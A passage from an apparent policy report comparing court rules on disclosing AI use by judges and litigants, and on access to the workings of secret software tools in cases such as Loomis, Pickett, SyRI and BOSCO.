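Grassley's inquiry also brought the federal courts' own AI policy to light. In a letter of 21 October 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the senator that a task force had sent interim guidance to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July. The letter describes the main points:

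- Judges and staff should not delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI.
- They should be extremely cautious about using it on novel legal questions.
- They should independently verify all AI output, and remain accountable for work done with it.
- Courts should consider defining the tasks for which people may use locally approved tools.
- Users should consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom, and whether disclosure fits with confidentiality, local rules and other obligations.

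A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed this guidance. Litigants also can't cite the guidance's exact wording, because the judiciary had not published it as of September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. Until the judiciary publishes it, the letter to Grassley is the best public evidence of what federal judges have been told.

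Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the working group, said in September that its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance. The group expects to present more recommendations within the next year. The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, would then consider them, so a permanent rule on disclosure could be more than a year away.

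### Places that require some disclosure

California has separate rules for administrative work and for deciding cases. Rule 10.430 governs the AI policies that courts must adopt for staff and for judges' non-adjudicative work. These policies must require disclosure when a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output, so a court might avoid the duty by lightly editing the output. When deciding cases, judges need only "consider whether to disclose" their use of generative AI to create content for the public.

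Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI, and specifically automated decision-making tools, in its judgments without first consulting the public. The Victorian Law Reform Commission groups this promise with duties to disclose, but a consultation would tell the public about the court's general plans, not whether a judge used AI in a particular litigant's case.

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to inform people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. For court tools, this duty starts with the other high-risk duties in December 2027, or later for some products already on sale. Spanish judges will then have to disclose some uses of AI that their national instruction apparently lets them keep private.

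Article 26(11) requires notice only to natural persons, so a company in a lawsuit gets none. It doesn't require the court to specify which part of the judgment the tool helped with, or to tell people before the judge decides. It also doesn't apply to tools outside the high-risk class, such as ordinary transcription software.

Latin America has some of the strongest rules. Paraguay's Supreme Court requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. The Universidad de los Andes database entry *Operational Policy establishing guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) lists the rules as mandatory and in force. A judge could still avoid disclosure by arguing that an AI summary was convenient but did not influence the process.

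In Colombia, judges and court staff must disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tools they used and how. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24 12243* (2024), the judiciary's set of AI rules, cites a survey in which nearly 92% of respondents considered guidelines necessary.

The Council of Europe's CEPEJ recommends that courts document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and it recognises the parties' right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted. In its May 2025 draft, UNESCO told judges to put chatbot text in quotation marks and cite it. This rule is practical if a judge copies a paragraph, but less so if the judge rewrites an AI draft until no sentence is wholly the tool's.

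CEPEJ also wants courts to use only interpretable models that reveal how they reach their decisions. Current language models can't do this reliably, because the explanation a model writes may not match the computation behind its answer. CEPEJ's request that a tool show the source of each statement is more realistic, and more useful to a judge checking a draft.

The table arranges the main rules roughly from the weakest duty to the strongest.

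| Place | Must the court tell the parties? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No general duty | Whether the judge checked the output |
| New South Wales, Victoria | No duty in the judges' guidelines | Whether judges and staff obey the limits |
| US federal courts | Users should consider it | The exact wording of the guidance |
| California, judges deciding cases | They should consider it | When silence would be wrong |
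| Brazil | The judge may choose | Whether a party can see the internal record |
| Canada's Federal Court | Not in individual cases | What would follow a consultation |
| EU, from December 2027 | Yes, individuals, for high-risk tools | When, and in how much detail |
| Paraguay | Yes, if AI influences the process | What counts as influence |
| Colombia | Yes, including which tool and how | How often judges comply |

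### What a party could do with the information

The usual argument for disclosure is based on the right to contest a decision. A party can't challenge the use of a tool it doesn't know about, so the court should say that it used the tool.

Disclosure would help more with omissions than with mistakes in the text of an order. The lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi found the mistakes there without knowing about the AI, because they could compare the orders with the case files and the law. But when a judgment ignores an argument, the losing party might assume that the judge found it weak. Learning that the judge worked from an AI summary would give the party a reason to ask whether the summary included the argument.

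In Colombia, the Constitutional Court was able to review a judge's use of AI because the judge had disclosed it. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena included his questions to ChatGPT, and its answers, in a ruling on a child's medical costs. The Constitutional Court examined this use in judgment T-323 of 2024. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot, and it ordered the judicial council to issue guidelines.

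A second argument is based on the purpose of written reasons, which let the parties see whether the judge understood their arguments, help an appeal court find errors and make the judge accountable. In the Australian case *DPP v Harika*, Justice Gillard held that the duty to give reasons ensures that judges consider the issues, and that people look at the reasons to check whether they did.

Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, has said that a language model trained on the country's law reports could probably produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment. Readers can therefore no longer infer from a well-reasoned judgment that a judge did the thinking. Disclosure would warn them not to make that inference automatically.

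But if reasons must be the judge's own, a judge who adopts an AI draft without thinking fails in that duty whether or not the judgment mentions AI. This argument supports a ban like the one in New South Wales at least as much as it supports disclosure. It is best used to show that a ban or a duty to review needs some record of AI use, because without one nobody could tell when a judge had broken the rule.

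### Clerks, search tools and private deliberation

Opponents of disclosure point out that judges don't announce which clerk drafted a paragraph or which database they searched. They argue that the judge signs the judgment and is responsible for all of it, so the parties should assess the result.

The comparison is convincing for some uses. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, Birss has said that he uploads finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check them for inconsistencies. A clerk or judicial assistant could do the same job more slowly. English judges also use AI to suggest redactions to finished judgments. Rozenberg's *Judging AI* reports that the tool has caught details that together could identify a person whose name the judge had removed. Both uses come after the judge has decided, so a notice would give the parties little they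 could use.

The comparison with a clerk is weaker when AI drafts the reasons. A judge can ask a clerk why a draft omits an argument and learn over months which mistakes that clerk tends to make. A clerk's mistakes affect one court's cases, while a fault in a popular drafting tool can affect thousands of cases at once. A vendor can also change the tool without the judge noticing. A judge's usual ways of supervising a clerk may therefore not work on software, although these differences don't make a clerk more accurate than a tool.

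Confidentiality is a better objection to disclosure, though it applies more to prompts and drafts than to the fact that a judge used AI. Judges in Victoria told the state's law reform commission that they worried about what would happen if their AI searches and prompts became known. These records, like the usage logs that vendors keep, could reveal a provisional view that the judge later abandoned.

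Publishing drafts would also put pressure on judges. If a tool's draft dismissed a claim that the judge then allowed, a defendant who saw the draft would probably quote it on appeal. CEPEJ recommends that judges never have to justify departing from an AI suggestion, but it also recommends that all parties have equal access to AI outputs. These recommendations are hard to reconcile when the output is a draft judgment.

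A sentence saying that the court used a named tool to summarise the submissions would reveal none of this. Some uses don't involve deliberation. Thomas said that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49% of its appeals last year, often by hand. If the tool misreads "did not consent" as "did consent", the appellant is the person most likely to notice. The court could send the appellant the typed version without exposing the judges' thinking.

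### What disclosure does to trust

Opponents also argue that a label such as "AI was used in preparing this judgment" would alarm people without informing them. The wording is too broad for a reader to tell whether the tool had proofread the judgment or written the reasons. A guide for judges lists 19 uses of generative AI, including proofreading opinions and drafting routine orders, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026).

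Good experimental evidence shows that disclosing AI use lowers trust, though none of it comes from courts. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others who used AI at work. People consistently trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who did not. The effect persisted when the wording of the disclosure changed, and it did not depend on whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought it accurate.

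In the last experiment, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, which complicates the case for silence. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure lowers trust in a judge by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. Silence would then lower trust less on average unless the chance of exposure was above 40%. An individual judge might well take that risk, but a judiciary with thousands of undisclosed uses is almost certain to see some exposed, as the American federal courts did, and people may then lose trust in other judges too.

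The results of these experiments may not fully apply to judges. A litigant can't choose another judge as a client can choose another designer, and probably cares a great deal about winning. The closest legal evidence is about AI that replaces the judge. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that Americans considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. The gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough people thought the decision was than with distinctively human qualities.

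If that finding also holds for judges who use AI as an aid, a court could limit the damage by disclosing what the AI was used for, the tool's error rate in a local test and what the judge checked. A court could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to read the same judgment with no notice, a notice saying only that AI was used, or a specific explanation. It should also check whether the notices help readers spot a planted error, since lowering trust in a bad judgment is a good result.

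Even if labels reduce trust, that is a weak reason to keep AI use secret. A court that keeps public confidence only because people don't know how it works will lose that confidence when they find out. But the possible loss of trust is a good reason not to label trivial uses, since readers would learn to distrust judgments in which AI did nothing important.

### Whether Brazil's internal record satisfies both sides

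Under Article 19(6) of Brazil's resolution, a judge who uses generative AI to help draft a decision may mention this in the text but doesn't have to. However, the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and audits.

Keeping the record this way deals with most of the objections to disclosure, because the judgment carries no label and the parties don't see prompts or abandoned drafts. The record also lets a court look for faults across many cases, which is the most important way in which AI should be treated differently from a clerk. The court could compare how often appeal courts overturn decisions drafted with and without AI, as long as it allowed for differences in the kinds of case.

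The record is much less useful to the parties. Article 19(6) gives them no right to see the entry for their own case. The bar association and public defenders can see the audit and monitoring reports, but these need not identify individual decisions. When there are reports or signs of a rights violation, the bar and prosecutors can also see impact assessments and ask the national committee to consider an audit. But a defendant who doesn't know that the judge used AI is unlikely to report a violation, so this safeguard will often fail when it is needed.

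The resolution also has a general principle that courts should inform users about AI "where applicable", as long as this doesn't compromise the efficiency or integrity of proceedings. A party could cite this principle when asking about a judge's use of AI, but its wording makes it easy for the court to refuse.

The court's system can record the use of tools connected to it, but it probably can't detect when a judge pastes text from a private chatbot subscription. Brazil relies on periodic reports from judges and managers to capture that use. A staff member who hides such use from the judge, or a judge who hides it from the court, would leave no automatic record.

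Suppose a court discovers in February that its drafting tool has ignored the second page of scanned petitions since December. With a good record of the tool's use, the court could list every affected decision within hours and write to the parties while they still had time to appeal. An English court without such a record would have to ask each judge to remember when they had used the tool. However, Article 19(6) does not require a Brazilian court to write to the parties.

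Brazil could fix much of this with two additions. Parties could have the right to ask whether the judge used generative AI in their case, which tool the judge used and for what task, but not to see the prompts or drafts. The court would also have to notify the parties whenever it found a fault that might have affected the decision in their case. An automatic record makes the answer easy to give, even if every losing party asks. The party would still have to find a mistake in the reasons.

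## When litigants and lawyers must declare AI use

Many courts have published rules on the parties' use of AI but have no duty to tell the parties about their own AI tools. The rules usually appear in a practice direction, an instruction on how to conduct proceedings before the court. Federal courts and the courts of five states in Australia had issued AI protocols by May 2026, according to the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026). The Ontario Bar Association's *Ontario Superior Court of Justice* (2026) reports that the court has practice directions on AI for civil, family and criminal cases.

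When a litigant declares AI use, the judge and the other side have a reason to check the document, much as a court's disclosure of its own AI use gives a litigant grounds to question a decision. The litigant's duty is easier to enforce than the court's, because the court can reject the document, order costs or refer a lawyer to a regulator. But a declaration reveals little about the tool. A litigant may declare that a chatbot wrote ten paragraphs without saying how often that chatbot is wrong, and nobody has to give the court a model card for a product that a litigant chose.

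### Declaring content that AI generated

Canada's Federal Court, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any litigation document with content "created or generated directly by AI". In the court's sample declaration, the party states that AI "was used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". A party doesn't have to declare a tool that only suggested changes for a person to consider and make. The test is whether the tool's role "resembles that of a co-author".

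Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*, reports how Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, applies this test. A lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare that use, even after confirming the cases are real. AI translations must also be declared, while grammar checkers and legal research software are exempt. The exemption for research software is hard to apply now that Westlaw and Lexis products use language models to write answers.

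Some American judges ask for more detail. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires filers to identify the AI-generated portions, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify every citation. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by an advisory body for England and Wales, quotes this order. Judge Vernon Broderick in New York also applies his disclosure rule to people without lawyers, according to Yeary (2026).

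### Disclosing AI use only if the court asks

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced a direction of 29 May under which parties need to disclose AI use only if the court asks. Court users should "be able to explain, if required, whether and how AI has been used", including which tool they used and how they reviewed its output. A careful lawyer will therefore keep notes, even though the court may never ask for them. Singapore's courts may similarly ask users to declare that they followed the guidance on AI.

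Requiring disclosure only when a judge asks spares most parties the paperwork, but a judge who doesn't notice an invented case won't have a reason to ask.

### Declaring that AI did not write the evidence

Since 1 September 2026, anyone who swears an affidavit or makes a witness statement for the Irish High Court must include a declaration "confirming that GenAI was not used for generating substantive content in the document" (Finn, 2026, *Irish High Court issues Practice Direction on use of GenAI*). The court can direct otherwise in a particular case. Experts must make a similar declaration and disclose the nature and extent of any AI use. For other documents, using AI does not in itself require disclosure, but the court may order a party to explain it.

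Courts apply stricter rules to evidence because it should be in the witness's own words. If a witness remembers that a car "might have been blue" and a chatbot changes this to "the car was blue", the statement becomes more definite than the witness's memory, and the judge can't see the change. New South Wales requires a declaration about AI use in affidavits and witness statements.

Ireland's Court of Appeal had made a broader statement in March 2026, in *Guerin v O'Doherty*. The appellant had cited cases that did not exist, and opposing counsel had wasted time searching for them. The court's president wrote that parties who use AI for research should "expressly inform both the other parties and the court". Lonergan (2026) points out in *Apparent Obligation On Litigation Parties To Disclose Use Of AI* that, read literally, this covers any AI research during a case, even if none of it reaches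 a written submission. High Court lawyers now have a judgment that calls for disclosure of AI research and a later direction that generally does not, so disclosing it is the safer course.

In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council proposed that lawyers who help prepare trial witness statements should declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Written arguments would need only the name of the lawyer responsible for them. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that respondents largely agreed about written arguments but were divided over witness statements.

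The council's working group also supports some disclosure by experts. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% said they had used AI in their role. The group is still considering whether disclosure for witness statements would "enhance, rather than complicate, the administration of justice", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* (2026). The final report is due by the end of 2026, but in early December the Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, listed only the interim report.

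A declaration about AI use in a document can't reveal every way AI affected the evidence. In an English rape trial, the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination and had likely questions and suggested answers on their phone. The witness had given their main account in a recorded interview long before, so a declaration that AI wasn't used in that account would have been true. The trial judge halted the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the jury could see the AI material and weigh the witness's answers accordingly.

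### Verifying without disclosing

Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers people without lawyers, and it applies whether or not the signer used AI. The state's supreme court adopted it mainly to replace various local orders on AI disclosure and certification, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). One of those orders, the 15th Judicial Circuit's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), is now marked as vacated. Penalties for a false representation range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

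New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in its *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), proposed a model rule under which signing a court paper would certify that the signer has reviewed it and that it contains no fabricated material. The committee also recommended that judges not require parties to disclose AI use when they file a paper. Baker Botts (2026) reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no AI orders and relies on sanctions for fake citations.

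The table shows how the four main examples would treat the same work by a lawyer.

| What the lawyer does with AI | Canada's Federal Court | Australia's family court | Irish High Court | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar | No declaration | Explain if asked | Explain if asked | No declaration |
| Finds cases, then reads them | Declare | Explain if asked | Disclose, to follow the Court of Appeal | Signature vouches for the citations |
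| Drafts three paragraphs of argument | Declare the paragraphs | Explain if asked | Explain if asked | Signature vouches for the citations |
| Rewrites a witness's account | Declare | Must not mislead; explain if asked | Not allowed unless the court directs otherwise | Not covered by this rule |

### How many parties declare

Almost nobody has complied with the Canadian rule. In 2024 the Federal Court received almost 28,000 filings, and "only three or four" declared AI use, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. The filings seem to be new cases, not documents, since more than 24,000 of them concerned immigration. If AI had helped write documents in just 1% of these cases, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

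Crampton offered three explanations: people were not using AI to draft, did not know about the rule, or were ignoring it. The first is unlikely to explain such a low number. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that over half the people at a recent immigration meeting said they used AI. Some may have used it only for tasks that need no declaration, so this doesn't show how many broke the rule.

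The Federal Court has used both education and penalties to get people to declare AI use. In November 2024, when it had received two declarations, it posted videos explaining the rule. By May 2025 it had received four or five. In June an associate judge ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for undeclared AI use, and in October Chief Justice Crampton threatened larger awards and contempt proceedings (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*). Crampton said that very few lawyers had made declarations even then.

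### Whether declarations reduce fabricated citations

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, is the best-known count of fabricated citations. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. The database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). It grew by about four cases a day up to May and about five a day after that.

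These numbers are a poor guide to how often parties file fake citations. The database leaves out fakes that nobody caught and those that a judge handled without a written decision. Its growth could reflect more AI use, more alert judges or a more thorough search for cases.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of courts with and without declaration rules. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) concludes from the rising number of cases with hallucinated citations that disclosure requirements are not working. But AI use has grown too, so the number could rise even if declarations made each AI-assisted filing safer. Comparing the number of cases per court would not settle the question either, because judges may adopt a declaration rule because of a bad experience and may then look harder for fake citations.

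Florida offers a better test of whether declarations help. In June 2026, the circuits with local disclosure orders lost them, and all circuits got the same verification rule. A researcher could check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after the change, in both these circuits and those that had no such orders. If fake citations became more common in the first group relative to the second, that would be good evidence that declarations had helped.

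### The case against declarations

Critics argue that AI is now part of ordinary software, so people may not know when they have used it. The Civil Justice Council expects that it may soon be hard to tell whether and how a lawyer used AI. Exempting familiar products doesn't solve this. The writing assistant Grammarly was among the tools involved in hallucination incidents up to December 2025, according to an analysis described by Social Science Space. Canada's co-author test is better than a list of exempt products because it depends on what the tool contributed. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026) goes a little further by covering content that AI "materially changed".

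Inconsistent orders also burden lawyers who appear before several judges, because they have to track a different rule for each. New York's committee, citing *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023), warns that many orders are vague and too broad, and may discourage useful work with AI.

Honest parties carry most of this burden. Canada's Federal Court promises that a declaration alone will not count against a party, but the other side will still check that party's citations more closely. Crampton replies that closer checking is the purpose of the rule. This would be convincing if most people who used AI declared it, but a judge who relied on declarations to decide what to check would have checked three or four cases in 2024.

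Enforcement doesn't correct the imbalance. The Canadian court discovered the immigration lawyer's undeclared AI use only because two citations were fake. A lawyer who hides AI use but cites real cases will probably never be caught, so courts mainly penalize people who have already broken the duty to be accurate.

New York's committee argues that once someone has properly checked a filing, the court has no reason to ask how they wrote it. This is persuasive for legal arguments, because a judge can look up a cited case whether or not AI suggested it, but much less so for witness statements, because nobody can look up what a witness remembers. For this reason, the declarations in Ireland and New South Wales are better justified than a general duty to disclose AI drafting.

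Declarations may also be useful from people without lawyers, who often can't verify an AI tool's answer and have no professional duties. *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian judges find these people's filings have become cleaner and longer but take more checking. Polished writing no longer shows that someone knew the law. Victoria's 2024 guidelines asked self-represented litigants to name the AI tool in the document, but asked lawyers to disclose AI use only where appropriate. Canada's Federal Court rejected having different rules for the two groups as unfair to people without lawyers. A question on the filing form would probably reach more self-represented litigants than a practice direction.

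A duty to verify can also fail, since American federal lawyers already had one when these incidents began. The *National Law Review* article proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the filing system can reject a brief with a missing copy, because an invented case would have no text to attach. But in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers submitted copies of invented opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The system would therefore have to compare each copy with an official source, and even then it would accept a real case that does not support the argument.

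### Why courts publish less about their own tools

Some courts are no stricter with the parties than with their own judges. England does not generally require judges or lawyers to disclose AI use, and New York's committee proposed no general duty for parties either. The imbalance between parties and judges is clearest in the American federal courts, where judges have issued public orders on parties' AI use since 2023, while the judiciary's guidance for its own judges was still unpublished in September 2026.

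Canada's Federal Court is more open, but it still requires more disclosure from parties than it provides itself. A party must declare an AI translation in the document itself, while the court announced in a general notice that its translators use AI. The court has also tested AI for bench memos, which prepare a judge for a case. Judges preferred the AI memos to those written by law clerks almost a quarter of the time. As of October 2025, clerks were not yet using AI to draft memos. If they start, it is unclear whether the court's promise to consult the public before using AI in its judgments would apply, since a memo can influence a decision without being part of it.

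One reason for the difference is that parties' mistakes are easier to find. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check a brief, but fewer people check the citations in a judgment. When an organisation checked decisions of Canada's Federal Court, it found dozens of inaccurate citations, and the chief justice said the court would review them (Mach, 2026, *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). Inaccurate citations have many causes, so this isn't evidence that judges used AI, but it shows that judgments need checking too.

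A court can impose a rule on the parties by publishing it, but a rule for judges has to respect judicial independence and the confidentiality of judges' prompts and drafts.

None of this justifies exempting judges from a public duty to verify. Using Florida's wording, a judge could certify that the authorities in a judgment "exist and are accurately cited" without disclosing any prompts. If that certification had been required, someone would have had to check the fake quotations in one of the two American rulings that judges withdrew in 2025.

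## Trade secrets and legal challenges for access to a tool's workings

A person who loses money or liberty partly because of a software tool may want to know how it works, but the vendor or public body may refuse to explain. Courts have reached different results. A Wisconsin court allowed the use at sentencing of a risk score calculated by a secret method, while a New Jersey court gave a murder defendant access to source code. Dutch, Spanish and EU courts have rejected claims of secrecy, although the Dutch court did not order the state to reveal its model. None of these cases involved a language model.

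### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three of the tool's risk scales. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

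Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the tool's formula as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that this kept him from checking the accuracy of information used to sentence him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument, reasoning that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as his number of arrests, and that the judge had seen the same report. The court added that he could point to other facts that suggested the score was wrong.

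This addresses only part of Loomis's complaint, because a score can be wrong even when every answer is right if the formula gives one of them too much weight. The secrecy also left the two sides disagreeing about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with men and women with women. The court accepted the use of gender without settling which side was right.

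Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about it, but the court refused.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and the judge must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

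- The vendor has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

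### Whether the warnings changed sentencing

Nobody seems to have measured whether Wisconsin judges rely less on COMPAS since the ruling, but the case gives some reason to doubt that they do. Loomis's report already included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing a sentence, and the judge cited them. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A judge could say so in almost any case, and the defendant would have difficulty disproving it.

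The warnings are also hard to apply. A judge who reads that some studies question the scores of minority offenders does not know whether to treat a score of 8 as a 7 or a 5. The ruling gave the vendor little reason to disclose more, since the vendor could keep its trade secret without losing its customer. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account by the vendor, now named equivant, presents the decision as approval for continued use of the tool.

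Sentencing records could show whether the warnings worked. COMPAS converts a more detailed raw score to a scale of one to ten, so two people with almost the same raw score can receive a 7 and an 8. If judges rely on the scale, people just above a cutoff between two scores should get harsher sentences than people just below it. If the warnings worked, that gap should have shrunk after July 2016.

### Source code under a protective order

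In April 2017 police saw two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Some of the DNA on these items was unsuitable for traditional analysis, so the state sent the data to the company Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, compares how well the data fit two explanations: that the suspect contributed to the sample, or that an unrelated person did. The results linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask.

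In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the defence asked for the DNA software's source code before cross-examining the company's co-founder at a hearing on the method's reliability. The trial judge refused, but the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court reversed the decision. It held that when the state relies on new DNA software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need can see the code and its development records, including tests, bug reports and change logs. The trial judge has to consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual property, and any other relevant factors.

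Access comes under a protective order, which limits what the defence may do with the material. According to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, the court wanted such orders to have "teeth" and mentioned criminal contempt, professional discipline and licence suspension.

Courts elsewhere had accepted that scientists could validate software like TrueAllele without seeing its code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards", because later courts had repeated an early observation without examining it. TrueAllele had validation studies, but none independently checked whether the code carried out the method correctly.

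The judges also cited earlier code reviews that had found faults. One revealed significant errors in a breathalyser used in New Jersey. Another, in 2017, showed that New York City's own DNA program, which prosecutors had relied on in thousands of cases, was unreliable. The court also wrote that analysts found errors in the rival program STRmix once its maker had to reveal the code, but STRmix (2021) replied that some of the information about its software in the briefs was incorrect.

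Loomis and Pickett both faced secret software, but at different stages of a criminal case. Before evidence like that against Pickett can go to trial, the prosecution has to show that the method is reliable. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so the Loomis court did not consider whether COMPAS would pass the usual test for scientific evidence. That difference is hard to defend, since either tool can lead to years in prison. There is also no hearing on the reliability of a judge's AI research or drafting assistant, because neither party offers its output as evidence.

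### Two secret government programs

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It could link 17 categories of personal data and assign points for each sign of possible fraud. A person whose total passed a cut-off could be the subject of a risk report, which the authorities could keep for two years without telling that person.

The Dutch state refused to reveal SyRI's model because people might then adapt their behaviour. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but The Hague District Court found in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020) that it could not check this description. The court also could not tell whether the state had dealt with the risk of bias, a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life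 and struck it down.

The government lost the whole SyRI system because of secrecy, but the claimants never saw the model, and people the system had flagged still could not find out why. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* reports that the court declined to order the model's disclosure and that the state did not appeal.

In Spain, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a non-profit watchdog, said it found that the program wrongly refused widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not. Civio (2025) says it first asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code, and two lower courts agreed.

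In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's supreme court overruled lower courts that had denied access to the code of BOSCO, a government program that checks eligibility for a discount. The court reasoned that the code contains the grounds for an automated refusal, because it translates the legal conditions for the discount into instructions. It gave little weight to the government's intellectual property, because the state had created the program for a public purpose, not to compete in a market. A ban on sharing or reusing the code could address the remaining risk.

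The government's better argument was that disclosure would create a security risk. Its experts warned that attackers could use the code to reach tax records or data on disability and domestic violence. The court accepted that disclosure increases the risk, but pointed out that this is true of any program, so a general exception would leave no right of access to code. It added that outside review can also expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

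A private vendor could argue that BOSCO does not apply to its product because it has to sell the product to recover its costs. The court's reasoning on intellectual property allows that argument, but its point that the code contains the reasons for a decision applies equally to a purchased program.

### The European right to an explanation

A person who wants to contest one decision may find a good explanation more useful than the tool's code. EU data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions made about them.

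An Austrian phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK's score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that Dun & Bradstreet gave only limited explanations, although a court had ordered it to explain the assessment.

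The EU's top court ruled in February 2025 that a company's explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge that decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A formula or a list of every step would not be enough, because few people could follow it. The court suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

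A company that believes a trade secret prevents an explanation must now show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. This is a sensible compromise, provided that the authority employs someone who can assess the material. The ruling also found an Austrian provision on trade secrets contrary to EU law, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. But the right to an explanation mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it would rarely apply to a judgment that a judge drafted with AI.

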